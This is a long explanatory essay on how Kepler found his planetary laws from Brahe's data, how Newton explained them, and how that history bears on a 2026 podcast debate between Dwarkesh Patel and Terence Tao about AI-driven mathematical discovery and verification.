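# Kepler, Newton and the history of mathematical discovery as a model for what AI may do to mathematics

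## The comparison between Kepler and AI

Johannes Kepler (1571–1630) was a German astronomer who found three laws describing how the planets move around the Sun. He worked them out from the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, which were the most precise of their time, but his explanations for them did not last. In the *Principia* of 1687, Isaac Newton showed that all three laws follow from his laws of motion and a force of gravity that weakens with the square of the distance. Kepler and Newton have become a stock example of discovery in which one person finds a pattern in data and another explains it.

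In March 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel used Kepler's example to ask what artificial intelligence might contribute to mathematics. His guest was Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the episode was titled *Terence Tao – Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*. Patel proposed that Kepler had worked much as an AI system might, by trying a great many relations and keeping the one that fitted. Tao partly agreed but thought this left out most of what makes science hard.

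### Kinds of reasoning and kinds of result

Deduction is reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If every planet orbits the Sun, and Mars is a planet, then Mars orbits the Sun. Induction infers a general rule from observed cases. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) gave a homely example in *Kinds of Reasoning*: a buyer boards a ship full of coffee, samples a hundred beans from every part of the hold, and concludes that the whole cargo has about the same value per bean. The buyer could be wrong. (Mathematical induction, a method of proof, shares the name but is a form of deduction.)

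Abduction means proposing a hypothesis because it would explain an observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) uses the discovery of Neptune as an example. In the nineteenth century, Uranus kept departing from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently suggested that an unseen planet was responsible, and astronomers soon found it.

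Peirce, who introduced the term "abduction", reduced it to a pattern. Someone observes a surprising fact; if hypothesis A were true, the fact would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* explains, Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that nobody can get a new idea this way, because hypothesis A already appears in the second step, so someone must have thought of it beforehand. Peirce's pattern helps pick out guesses worth testing, but it doesn't explain where they come from, which is what Patel's comparison is meant to explain.

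An empirical law is a formula that fits data without showing why it holds. Kepler's third law, for example, states that the square of the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The cube of 5.2 is about 141, and the square root of 141 is about 11.9, so Jupiter's year should last about 11.9 of ours, which matches its observed length. The formula doesn't explain why the powers are two and three.

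The nearest thing in mathematics is a conjecture, a precise statement that people believe on some evidence but have not proved. The twin prime conjecture, for example, holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. It was still unproved when Tao told Patel that mathematicians are convinced of it because the primes behave in many ways like a random set of numbers, and a random set that dense would contain infinitely many such pairs.

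A proof is a deduction from accepted assumptions that covers every case. One example is the proof that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. Any odd number is one more than twice some whole number, so the two numbers are 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 for some whole numbers a and b. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even whatever a and b are. Checking a million pairs would give good inductive evidence for the statement but would not prove it.

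A formal proof states an argument in a language so exact that a program such as Lean can check every step. Lean rejects small gaps that a human reader would accept, and Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, estimate that writing a formal proof takes five to ten times the effort of writing the ordinary one. In return, the author can be nearly certain that the proof is correct. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery by AI, treats Lean as the ideal case because it accepts no false proof of the statement it is given. A laboratory test of a new molecule, by contrast, can pass a bad candidate or fail a good one.

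Lean can guarantee that a statement follows from its assumptions, but not that either describes the world correctly. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026), AI agents built mathematical models of everyday problems, such as the cooling of a cup of coffee, and derived the answers in Lean. A person then reviewed the assumptions, definitions and conclusions. Lean can confirm that a formula follows from a law of cooling, but finding out whether coffee obeys that law requires measuring its temperature. Similarly, a program could check that Newton's force law yields Kepler's ellipses, but showing that such a force acts on the planets would still require observations like Brahe's.

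### Kepler as a "high-temperature LLM"

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Systems first trained on this simple task can go on to write, calculate and reason in text.

Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Suppose a model is continuing the words "The orbit of Mars is" and gives "elliptical" a probability of 70%, "circular" 20% and "oval" 10%. At a temperature of 1, it picks the words at those rates. At any other temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The probabilities become roughly 52%, 28% and 20% at a temperature of 2, and 91%, 7% and 2% at a temperature of one half.

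A "high-temperature LLM" often tries options it rates as unlikely, and Patel thought Kepler had worked the same way. In his telling, Kepler spent some twenty years trying random relationships. The third law appeared as an aside in *The Harmonics of the World*, a book about the musical harmonies of the planets that also connects the Earth's notes, mi-fa-mi, with famine and misery. Brahe's data showed which of the many relationships was real, and Newton could then use that relationship to reach the law of gravity. Patel argued that language models can also try many relationships, as long as they have a bank of data like Brahe's to check against. He imagined millions of AI systems searching for the equivalent of the third law in every field, with each result waiting for someone to explain it.

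The temperature metaphor is limited. Raising a model's temperature makes it choose less likely options more often, but it doesn't change their order or help the model distinguish good options from bad ones, so success depends entirely on checking the results. Patel made this point, and he also gave his imaginary Kepler a bias towards geometry, so the search he described was not entirely random.

### Tao's reply

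Tao agreed that Kepler must have tried many ideas that failed, and guessed that he never published a good number of them. Having ideas gets the prestige, but it is one of perhaps a dozen components of science, along with choosing a fruitful problem, collecting data, testing the hypothesis and explaining the result to others. Tao argued that ideas need an equal amount of verification, and that without it they are "slop", worthless material produced in bulk. Brahe therefore deserves celebrating alongside Kepler, because his measurements were ten times as precise as any before them and Kepler needed the extra decimal place.

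Even good data may have too few points to support a reliable rule. Kepler based his third law on six planets, and Tao thought he was quite lucky that six points led him to the right answer. Johann Bode, a later astronomer, fitted a different rule to the distances of the same planets. Uranus and the asteroid Ceres fit the rule when astronomers discovered them, but Neptune was far from the predicted distance.

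Tao said AI has cut the cost of generating ideas to almost zero, much as the internet did for the cost of communication. That alone does not make knowledge abundant, because another stage of research now limits progress. If people can produce thousands of theories for a single problem, somebody has to check them, and journals were already reporting floods of AI-generated submissions. Scientists can debate one paper and reach a consensus within a few years, but they have no way of doing that for a thousand papers a day.

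Checking an idea means judging whether it matters as well as whether it is correct. In the 1940s, engineers at Bell Labs were writing many papers about transmitting signals, and one paper introduced the bit, an idea that went on to transform several fields. Patel asked how anyone would spot the next such idea among millions of papers by AI. Tao answered that ideas are judged largely by the test of time. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' motions, but his predictions were worse than those of Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, which astronomers had been adjusting for more than a thousand years, so a comparison of accuracy would have favoured the wrong system. The worth of an idea also depends on what other people later do with it, so Tao doubted that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, could ever teach this kind of judgement.

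Patel discussed the problem with the quantum-computing pioneer Michael Nielsen in an April 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. The Greek astronomer Aristarchus had proposed a Sun-centred system in antiquity, and critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift as the Earth moved. Astronomers first measured that shift in 1838, long after they had accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun. Nielsen explained such cases by saying that science gets stuck where its existing methods fail, so there is no procedure to follow at the places that matter most. Hand-picked cases like these can't show how often scientists trust their judgement ahead of the evidence and are wrong, but they do show that a good data set doesn't always decide which theory scientists accept.

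Tao had made the argument more briefly two weeks before Patel's episode, at a public event recorded in OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026). He said that the amount of automation people can use before it turns into slop is roughly proportional to how stringent their verification is. He expected the fastest progress where a computer can check the answer, as in much of combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), and slower progress on new definitions, strategies and broad theories, where only an expert can give an informed opinion.

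*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) reaches a similar view by considering laboratory science, but with the correction that ideas are cheap rather than free, because every model call and simulation costs money. Selection therefore starts before any candidate reaches a laboratory, with deciding which lines of thought to spend more computing on.

Tao's account of the bottleneck shifted within months. In September, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the scarce resource was now promising problems to work on. He said the mere rumour that someone was working on a problem could set off enough AI effort to solve it before the original project could develop, and he worried that mathematicians would stop sharing their best directions. By October, in the slides for his lecture *Math 2.0* (2026), he was describing an era of "proof abundance". The change fits the rule he gave in March.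 Lean can check a proof but not whether the theorem was worth proving, so checking proofs stopped being the constraint while judging which theorems are worth proving remained one. His March forecasts about which hard problems would resist AI have fared less well.

### Three claims in one comparison

Patel's comparison treats three separate claims as one. The first is that discovery often precedes proof or explanation. Kepler published the third law in 1619, 68 years before Newton explained it in the *Principia*. Carl Friedrich Gauss made a table of prime numbers and conjectured from it that the number of primes up to X is close to X divided by its natural logarithm, but he could not prove it. It is harder to establish how common such cases are, because people remember the guesses that turned out to be right.

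The claim that discovery is mostly trial and error goes further, because people can also reach unproved results by careful reasoning. Peirce thought Kepler had done this. Replying to John Stuart Mill, who held that Kepler had merely described the facts, Peirce said that Kepler never changed his theory "capriciously" and had a sound reason for each modification. He called the work the greatest piece of abductive reasoning ever performed. He also concluded that when two theories fit the observations equally well, one reached by reasoned steps has a stronger claim to belief than one found at random. Statisticians would recognise the worry, since anyone who tries enough formulas will eventually find one that fits by luck.

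Peirce, though, was writing about Kepler's work on the orbit of Mars, which led to his first two laws, while Patel's best evidence is the third law. Both could therefore be right about their own examples.

The last claim is that machines can therefore do what Kepler did. Even if Kepler worked by trial and error, this follows only if there is a reliable check and the right idea is among those the machine proposes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that abduction, or choosing the best available explanation, may only give you "the best of a bad lot". *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* describes a system that Pal and colleagues ran for as many as 2,000 iterations. It kept finding new connections, but late in the run these were connections among ideas it already had. Similarly, Tao reported in March that AI tools were good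 at trying every standard technique on a problem, but when those failed, following up the tools' suggestions often wasted more time than it saved.

Machines might succeed even if Peirce is right that Kepler did not search at random. Klowden and Tao observe that AI models now produce verifiable proofs without directly reproducing human habits such as trying special cases and then generalising. A machine could reach a result like Kepler's by a route he never took, in which case we can infer little about its chances from his biography.

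Five kinds of evidence bear on these claims. The historical record and theories of plausible reasoning (how far a pattern or an analogy should raise our confidence) help to establish how people made discoveries and when they were justified in believing them. The evidence about machines comes from experiments that test whether they can repeat old discoveries, the record of what AI had found and proved by December 2026, and surveys and statements from the researchers who work with it.

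## How Kepler found his three laws

Kepler's first law states that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. An ellipse is an evenly flattened circle, and its two foci are the points inside it whose distances to any point on the curve add up to the same total. The second law, or area law, states that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when nearer the Sun. The third law relates the length of a planet's year to its distance from the Sun.

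Kepler found the area law before the ellipse, and he used it to work out the shape of the orbit. Tao's retelling on Patel's podcast put the ellipse first, which makes it look as if Kepler read it directly from Brahe's data. Kepler described his false starts at unusual length, so anyone with a theory of discovery can find material in his books. Historians have checked some of those descriptions against his manuscripts and calculations and found that the descriptions are not always accurate.

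### The nested solids of 1596

In 1595 Kepler was a young mathematics teacher in Graz, in Austria, and wanted to know why there were exactly six planets and what determined their distances from the Sun. By his own account, quoted in the historian Owen Gingerich's encyclopedia entry *Johannes Kepler* (2008), he lost "almost the whole summer" on schemes that failed. On 19 July, while drawing a diagram for his class, he noticed that a series of triangles inside a circle outlined a smaller circle, and that the two circles were in nearly the same proportion as the orbits of Saturn and Jupiter. He tried other flat figures for the other planets without success, and then thought of using solids.

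There are only five regular solids, meaning solids whose faces are identical regular polygons that meet in the same way at every corner. Six planets have five gaps between them. Kepler imagined a solid in each gap, with its corners touching the sphere of the outer planet and its faces touching the sphere of the inner one. Each shape fixes the ratio between the radii of the two spheres. For a cube, the inner radius is 1/√3, or about 0.577, of the outer radius.

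| Gap | Solid | Ratio from the solid | Ratio from Copernicus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn to Jupiter | Cube | 0.577 | 0.635 |
| Jupiter to Mars | Tetrahedron | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Mars to Earth | Dodecahedron | 0.795 | 0.757 |
| Earth to Venus | Icosahedron | 0.795 | 0.794 |
| Venus to Mercury | Octahedron | 0.577, adjusted to 0.707 | 0.723 |

The ratios account for the variation in each planet's distance from the Sun. For Mercury, Kepler replaced the sphere that touches the octahedron's faces with a larger one that fits inside the square formed by its edges, which cut the error from 20% to 2%. He excused the 9% error for Jupiter on the grounds that the planet was so far away.

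Kepler put the cube between Jupiter and Saturn. Tao told Patel it went between the Earth and Mars, where it would have given a ratio of 0.577 instead of Copernicus's 0.757. The theory was already off by about 10% for the worst gap in 1596, when Kepler was comparing his solids with Copernicus's distances, though Tao said this error turned up once Kepler had Brahe's data. Better data did not make Kepler drop the idea. In his fifties he reissued the book with its text unchanged and added notes pointing to his later work.

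Kepler also asked in this book what makes the planets move. Copernicus had noticed that planets farther from the Sun take longer to go round it, and Kepler thought this was because a driving force from the Sun weakened with distance. After several trials he settled on a formula for neighbouring planets, which amounts to dividing the shorter period by the average of the two. Jupiter takes 11.86 years and Saturn 29.46, so the average is 20.66 and the ratio 0.574. Copernicus's figure for the ratio of their distances was 0.572. (Gingerich describes the formula as a square root, but Kepler's printed results fit the averaging rule.)

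| Pair | Kepler's 1596 rule | Copernicus | What the third law gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter/Saturn | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.545 |
| Mars/Jupiter | 0.274 | 0.290 | 0.293 |
| Earth/Mars | 0.694 | 0.658 | 0.656 |
| Venus/Earth | 0.762 | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Mercury/Venus | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.535 |

The third law would have fitted Copernicus's figures better than Kepler's 1596 rule did for every pair of planets except Jupiter and Saturn. So Kepler already had good enough data for the law 22 years before he found it. If he was working like a high-temperature search engine in 1596, he stopped too soon, because a patient search through simple powers would probably have turned it up.

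### Brahe's observations

Kepler sent his book to leading astronomers. Brahe called the nested solids a clever and polished speculation. Kepler wanted Brahe's observations to get more accurate planetary distances and to learn how far off-centre each orbit was, which the solids didn't explain. He visited Brahe near Prague in February 1600 and joined him for good that October, after the Catholic authorities banished him from Graz for refusing to convert.

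The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler* describes Kepler's first contact with Brahe as extremely traumatic. Brahe was accusing another astronomer, Nicolaus Ursus, of plagiarism, and Ursus had printed an admiring letter from the young Kepler in an attack on Brahe. Brahe made Kepler write the rebuttal. He guarded his data, mentioning a detail about one planet at dinner one day and about another the next, but he assigned Kepler to work on Mars.

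This was lucky. The orbit of Mars is only 0.43% narrower than it is long, but Brahe's observations were accurate enough to show it. The orbits of Jupiter and Saturn are too nearly circular for the difference to show. Mercury's orbit is more stretched, but Kepler's method for Mars depended on observations made when the planet was opposite the Sun in the sky, and Mercury and Venus never are.

Brahe died in October 1601, after he and Kepler had worked together for less than ten months. Kepler succeeded him as imperial mathematician within two days. Kepler had some right to use Brahe's observations, since Brahe had urged him on his deathbed to finish the planetary tables they were preparing, though Tao said that Kepler "just stole the data". The emperor had offered Brahe's heirs 20,000 talers for the observations but paid only a few thousand, so the heirs still had a claim, and their objections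 helped delay Kepler's book on Mars until 1609.

Brahe's observations were typically accurate to about two arcminutes. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about thirty arcminutes across.

### The circle that missed by eight arcminutes

Since Ptolemy, astronomers had put each planet on a circle centred some distance from the body it orbited. On the far side of the centre they placed a point called the equant, from which the planet would appear to move at a steady rate. This made the planet move faster on one side of its circle than on the other, as real planets do.

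Before Kepler, astronomers measured a planet's motion from the centre of the Earth's orbit rather than from the Sun. Kepler measured from the Sun because he thought a force had to come from a body, not from an empty point. Brahe objected that his theory already agreed well with observation. Kepler answered that Brahe had tested it mostly at oppositions, when Mars is opposite the Sun in the sky and the choice makes little difference. At other times the two methods could differ by more than a degree.

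The choice soon led Kepler to a simpler account of how Mars moves north and south of the Sun's path through the sky. Earlier astronomers had needed complicated models to explain this motion. Kepler found that the planet's orbit lies in a single flat plane, which passes through the Sun and has a constant tilt of one degree and fifty arcminutes. Tufts University's lecture notes *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014) describe this as the first success of Kepler's physics.

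He then fitted a circle to the orbit of Mars. He needed four quantities: the direction in which Mars is farthest from the Sun, the time it gets there, and the distances of the circle's centre and of the equant from the Sun. He chose four of twelve oppositions, guessed, calculated, adjusted the guess and repeated. This took at least seventy trials, and he asked any reader who found the procedure tedious to take pity on him. The finished model predicted the other eight oppositions with an average error of about 50 arcseconds and a worst error of just over two arcminutes.

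Kepler rejected this model because it gave the wrong distances, even though its predictions of Mars's direction were as accurate as Brahe's data. A search that rewarded only accurate directions would have stopped there. The model placed the centre of the circle a little more than 0.6 of the way from the Sun to the equant, whereas distances calculated from the observations put it about halfway. Earlier astronomers had accepted one model for a planet's progress round the sky and another for how far it strays north and south, but Kepler wanted a single model of the path that Mars actually takes. When he moved the centre to the halfway point, the predicted directions were wrong by up to eight arcminutes.

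Before Brahe, astronomers accepted errors of ten arcminutes, so they would have accepted this model. Kepler wrote that God had given astronomers a diligent observer in Brahe, and that these eight arcminutes alone had led to a total reformation of astronomy. He kept the rejected model, which he called the "vicarious hypothesis", to calculate the direction of Mars from the Sun on any date.

### Finding the Earth's orbit first

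Kepler had to work out the orbit of Mars from observations made on a moving Earth, so any error in the Earth's position caused an error in the position of Mars. Copernicus had made the Earth the only planet that moved at a constant speed. Kepler thought this made no physical sense, because he expected the Sun to drive the Earth faster when the two were closer. If he was right, part of the apparent change in the Sun's speed through the year came from a real change in the Earth's speed, and the Sun was only about half as far from the centre of the Earth's orbit as astronomers believed.

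He tested this with observations of Mars taken 687 days apart, the time Mars takes to orbit the Sun. Mars was therefore in the same place each time, but the Earth was 43 days short of completing two orbits, so its position changed. The Sun, the Earth and Mars form a triangle, and Kepler knew the directions of all three sides: Sun to Earth from Brahe's theory of the Sun, Sun to Mars from the vicarious hypothesis, and Earth to Mars from Brahe's observations. Three directions fix the shape of a triangle but not its size, so he could work out the Earth's distance from the Sun as a fraction of Mars's. Mars's distance was the same each time, so he could compare the results from different dates.

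Kepler's triangles gave values from 0.0153 to 0.025 for the distance between the Sun and the centre of the Earth's orbit, as a fraction of the orbit's radius. Brahe's value was 0.0358. Kepler's values were somewhere near half of that, and his physics had led him to expect exactly half, so he adopted 0.018 instead of averaging his results. The modern figure is about 0.017.

Correcting the Earth's orbit removed most of the error in the predictions for Mars. *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* (Gingerich, 2011) reports that in August 1593 Brahe saw Mars more than four degrees from its place in the Copernican tables and, in the opposite direction, more than five degrees from its place in the older Ptolemaic tables. The correction reduced the largest errors from nearly five degrees to about half a degree. Kepler's later refinements, including the famous ellipse, brought them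 down to about two arcminutes.

### From the wrong physics to the area law

The University of Virginia's lecture *More Kepler* gives modern figures for the relationship Kepler noticed next. At its farthest from the Sun, the Earth is 94.5 million miles away and moves at 18.2 miles per second. At its nearest, it is 91.4 million miles away and moves at 18.8 miles per second. The distance is about 3% smaller and the speed about 3% greater, so speed is inversely proportional to distance at these two points. Kepler assumed this was true throughout the orbit.

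After reading William Gilbert's book on magnets, Kepler also proposed a cause for the planets' motion. He suggested that the Sun spins and carries round something like a magnetic field, which pushes the planets along and weakens with distance.

To predict where Mars would be on a given date, Kepler had to work out how long it took to cover each part of its orbit. If speed is inversely proportional to distance from the Sun, the time Mars takes over a short stretch is proportional to its distance there, and the time for a long stretch is proportional to the sum of many such distances. Today we would find that sum with calculus, which didn't exist yet, so Kepler divided the circle into one-degree pieces and added up the distances by hand. Then he saw that the lines from the Sun to Mars fill the area swept out as Mars moves, so he used that area as a shortcut in place of the sum.

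He knew that the two were not the same, and he called the method imperfect in the chapter's title. He tested it on the Earth, got a result within 34 arcseconds of Brahe's theory of the Sun, and kept using it.

Kepler's rule that a planet's whole speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun was wrong, but the area shortcut he used to approximate it was exact. In a short time, the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out a thin triangle whose area is half the distance times the planet's sideways movement, meaning movement at right angles to that line. For equal areas in equal times, distance times sideways speed must therefore stay constant, so only the sideways part of the speed is inversely proportional to distance. The sideways speed equals the whole speed only at the nearest and farthest points of the orbit, where the planet is moving neither towards the Sun nor away from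 it.

*Astronomia nova* (1609), Kepler's book on Mars, never states the area law clearly. According to MacTutor's *Kepler's Planetary Laws*, the work that underpins the law is in Book V of his later textbook, the *Epitome of Copernican Astronomy* (1621).

### The oval and the ellipse

Kepler now combined the area law with a circular orbit for Mars. The predictions were right at the nearest and farthest points and halfway between them, but the predicted position was eight arcminutes ahead of the true one an eighth of the way round the orbit, and eight behind it three eighths of the way round. The predicted planet was therefore moving too slowly along the sides of the orbit. By the area law it would move faster there if it had less area to sweep out, so the orbit had to be narrower at the sides. Triangulation confirmed that the orbit was an oval but did not show which kind.

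Kepler did not propose at this point that the orbit was an ellipse, the best-known oval in geometry, because he had no physical reason to expect one. He supposed that Mars moved itself round a small circle while the Sun pushed it along, which gave an egg-shaped orbit with one end blunter than the other. He couldn't calculate areas inside an egg, so he used an ellipse as an approximation. In July 1603 he complained to the astronomer David Fabricius that if only the orbit were a perfect ellipse, the work of Archimedes and Apollonius would be enough. He didn't realise until 1605 that the orbit was in fact an ellipse.

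The ellipse he was using as an approximation was too narrow. It gave errors of about eight arcminutes in the opposite direction to those of the circle, so the true orbit had to be about halfway between the two. The approximate ellipse was narrower than the circle by 858 parts in 100,000 on each side, and half of that is 429. Kepler then happened to notice the number 1.00429 in a different calculation. It was the secant (one divided by the cosine) of the angle at Mars between the direction of the Sun and the direction of the orbit's centre, when Mars is at the side of its orbit. This led him to a formula for the distance of Mars from the Sun at every point:

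distance = r × (1 + e cos x)

Here r is half the orbit's longest diameter, e is the Sun's distance from the centre as a fraction of r (about 0.093 for Mars), and x is an angle that goes from 0° at the planet's farthest point from the Sun to 180° at its nearest. Kepler checked the formula against his triangulated distances, and it agreed within their uncertainty.

Kepler then used the formula to build a curve with slightly puffed-out cheeks, and found that it disagreed with the observations. According to Gingerich's encyclopedia entry, the curve does agree with them, and Kepler had miscalculated. He realised by now that an ellipse would work, but he couldn't see why Mars would follow one, and wrote that he was "almost driven to madness". Eventually he saw that his existing theory explained it. He had been supposing that magnetic fibres in the planet made the Sun attract it on one half of its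 orbit and repel it on the other, so that it moved towards and away from the Sun. Calculated correctly, that motion produces an ellipse.

Kepler had an explanation for his laws, although Tao said he didn't. The full title of *Astronomia nova* describes it as a physics of the sky, and McMullin (1998), in *Kepler, Johannes (1571–1630)*, credits him with the idea of forces between the Sun and planets that depend on distance, which pointed the way for Newton. Kepler's explanation was wrong. He didn't know that a moving body keeps moving unless something stops it, so he thought the planets needed a constant push from behind.

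Scholars still dispute how well Kepler's evidence supported the ellipse. Gingerich points out that Kepler had tried other ovals that could have fitted the observations equally well, and that Fabricius matched the observations with a combination of circles, a model Kepler rejected because it had no physical basis. The Tufts notes make a stronger case for Kepler. If the area law is true, only an ellipse, or something extremely close to one, puts Mars in the right place at the right time. But this argument depends on the area law, which Kepler had introduced as a convenient approximation and for which he had the least evidence. The best evidence for both the ellipse and the area law was that together they matched 28 of Brahe's observations with an average error under three arcminutes and a largest error under six.

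### Donahue's finding

In 1988 the historian William Donahue, who was translating *Astronomia nova* into English, reported that Kepler had misrepresented one of its tables. According to the website Kepler's Discovery, Kepler presented the positions in the table as triangulated from observations, but Donahue found that Kepler had calculated them from the ellipse. Their agreement with the ellipse is therefore not evidence for it. Donahue argued that triangulation was too imprecise to have revealed the orbit, and that Kepler used it only to guide his theorising.

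*The New York Times* reported in 1990 that Kepler had fabricated his data. One of the editors of Kepler's collected works published a detailed reply in German, *Kepler's complicated way to truth*. A reviewer sided with the reply, partly on the weak evidence that Kepler was deeply religious and would have thought lying a sin. The reviewer also argued that the disputed passage is complicated enough for competent scholars to read it differently, which is a better reason for caution about Kepler's motives.

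Donahue's finding affects how far to trust Kepler's account of discovering the ellipse, but not the ellipse itself, which later astronomers confirmed in other ways. According to the Tufts notes, Voelkel's study of Kepler's manuscripts, *The Composition of Kepler's Astronomia nova* (2001), showed that Kepler had not reached his conclusions by the route his book lays out. Kepler arranged *Astronomia nova* to lead astronomers step by step from the old theory to the new one, although it reads like a research diary.

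This weakens Peirce's reading more than Patel's. Peirce admired Kepler for never changing his theory without a sound reason, but a writer who rearranges his steps to persuade will naturally give each one a sound reason. The letters to Fabricius are safer evidence, because Kepler wrote them before he knew what he would find. They do show him stuck on the oval for a long time, and wishing the orbit were an ellipse two years before he believed it was.

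### The third law

The third law, which relates a planet's period to its distance from the Sun, appeared in *Harmonice mundi* (*The Harmony of the World*, 1619). There Kepler used music to try to explain why God had departed from the simple plan of the nested solids. He compared the fastest and slowest speeds of each planet, as seen from the Sun, and found that the ratios matched musical intervals. He found the third law in the course of this work.

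Kepler wrote that the idea for his third law came to him on 8 March 1618, that he rejected it as false because of a calculation mistake, and that he returned to it on 15 May and found it was right. His own account is the only source for these dates. He finished the manuscript of *Harmonices Mundi* on 27 May but kept revising the last part while the printer was setting the type.

If a planet's period is in years and its distance from the Sun is in units of the Earth's distance, the square of the period should equal the cube of the distance. The table uses modern values, and the last column shows the error in Kepler's own distances, based on figures in Tufts University's *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014).

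| Planet | Distance | Period (years) | Distance cubed | Period squared | Error in Kepler's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.3871 | 0.2408 | 0.0580 | 0.0580 | 0.25% |
| Venus | 0.7233 | 0.6152 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.11% |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 3.540 | 3.538 | 0.01% |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 140.9 | 140.7 | 0.05% |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.46 | 867.4 | 867.9 | 0.38% |

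Cubing a number roughly triples a small percentage error in it, so the 0.38% error for Saturn would become about 1.1%. Kepler's own figures therefore fitted well but not perfectly.

Kepler called his third law "absolutely certain and exact", which counts against Tao's suggestion that he gave it less prominence than the other two because he sensed that six points were too few. He did state it in *Harmonice mundi* with little comment and without setting out the evidence beside it, although the numbers needed to check it are elsewhere in the book. But he was hardly more forthcoming about the area law in *Astronomia nova*. He was also delighted, and in the introduction to the last part of *Harmonice mundi* he announced that he was yielding to a "sacred frenzy". In the *Epitome* he gave the law a long physical explanation and applied it to the four moons of Jupiter that Galileo had discovered,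 where it held to within about 30%.

Kepler explained his third law by supposing that a planet's period grows with the length of its path and the amount of matter in the planet, and shrinks with the strength of the Sun's push and the planet's volume, since a bigger planet catches more of the push. The path grows in proportion to distance and the push weakens in proportion to it, so together they make the period grow as the square of the distance. The true power is one and a half. To get it, Kepler had to assume that a planet's density is inversely proportional to the square root of its distance from the Sun, which would make Saturn about a third as dense as the Earth. He had almost no evidence for this. Physics had guided his research on Mars, but here he already knew the law and chose the densities to fit it.

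### Was it trial and error?

Kepler divided the roughly twenty years between the nested solids and the third law, which Patel describes as twenty years of random trials, among several projects. He worked on Mars from 1600 to 1605, with long interruptions for a book on optics. He mostly set aside his work on cosmic harmony from the time he left Graz until about 1616, and in between he moved to Linz, calculated planetary tables and wrote a book about the volume of wine barrels.

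Very little of Kepler's work on Mars was random. His seventy trials were successive approximations to the solution of a hard set of equations, much as a computer would solve them today. His larger choices, such as measuring from the Sun, correcting the Earth's speed and linking speed to distance, came from the idea that the Sun drives the planets. Gingerich told Scientific American that it is a myth that Kepler discovered the ellipse by fitting a curve to Brahe's records. Barker and Goldstein argued in 2001 that theology was crucial to how Kepler derived the ellipse. According to a response on the website Intellectual Mathematics, he found the two laws behind that derivation essentially from the data, with the help of intermediate models.

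His physics also slowed him down. It led him to prefer an egg-shaped orbit to an ellipse, and probably kept him from testing the ellipse seriously even though he was already using one in his calculations. A program with no views about physics might have found the ellipse sooner. But it might also have stopped at the vicarious hypothesis, since that model already predicted the direction of Mars as accurately as Brahe could measure it.

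The third law is closer to what Patel had in mind. Kepler had a reason to look for a link between period and distance, and had been looking since 1596, but his physics gave him no reason to expect that the period would vary as the distance to the power of one and a half. He found that power by comparing numbers. He never said how many other formulas he tried, so nobody can tell how long the search was or how lucky he got.

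Another problem with Patel's account is that Brahe's data did not let Kepler separate his good ideas from his bad ones. Patel took the notes that Kepler gave the Earth, mi-fa-mi, for astrology, but Kepler had checked them. Mi and fa are a semitone apart, so their frequencies are in the ratio 16 to 15, or 1.067. The Earth's fastest and slowest speeds, as seen from the Sun, are in the ratio 1.069. The Earth's notes matched the data almost as well as the third law did, and Kepler believed in both.

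## How Newton explained Kepler's laws and found results of his own

Kepler had no way to tell that his third law would last and that the Earth's notes would not. Isaac Newton (1642–1727) showed that the law follows from a force of gravity that weakens with the square of the distance, which gave astronomers a reason to keep it. Newton's theory gives no reason for the Earth to match a semitone, so that match now looks like a coincidence.

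Patel said on his podcast that combining Kepler's third law with F = ma and the formula for acceleration in a circle gives an inverse-square force. This is correct for circular orbits, and the argument takes only a few lines.

### From the third law to the inverse square

A body with no force on it moves in a straight line at a steady speed. A planet that moves round a circle must therefore be falling towards the centre all the time. Suppose it moves at speed v on a circle of radius r. In a short time t it would travel a distance vt along a straight line and end up slightly too far out, by a distance d. By Pythagoras' theorem,

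(r + d)² = r² + (vt)²

Because d is tiny, we can ignore d², which leaves 2rd = v²t², or d = ½(v²/r)t². A body that starts from rest with acceleration a falls ½at² in time t, so the planet's acceleration towards the centre is

a = v²/r

The planet covers the circumference, 2πr, in its period T, so v = 2πr/T and

a = 4π²r/T²

By the third law T² = kr³, where k is the same for every planet. Substituting this gives

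a = (4π²/k) × 1/r²

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its acceleration towards the Sun is about 27 times smaller.

In *The Mathematical Principles*, the English translation of the *Principia*, Newton sets out the evidence for Kepler's third law before he uses it. Kepler had put Saturn 9.510 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the French astronomer Ismaël Boulliau had put it at 9.542. The third law gives 9.540.

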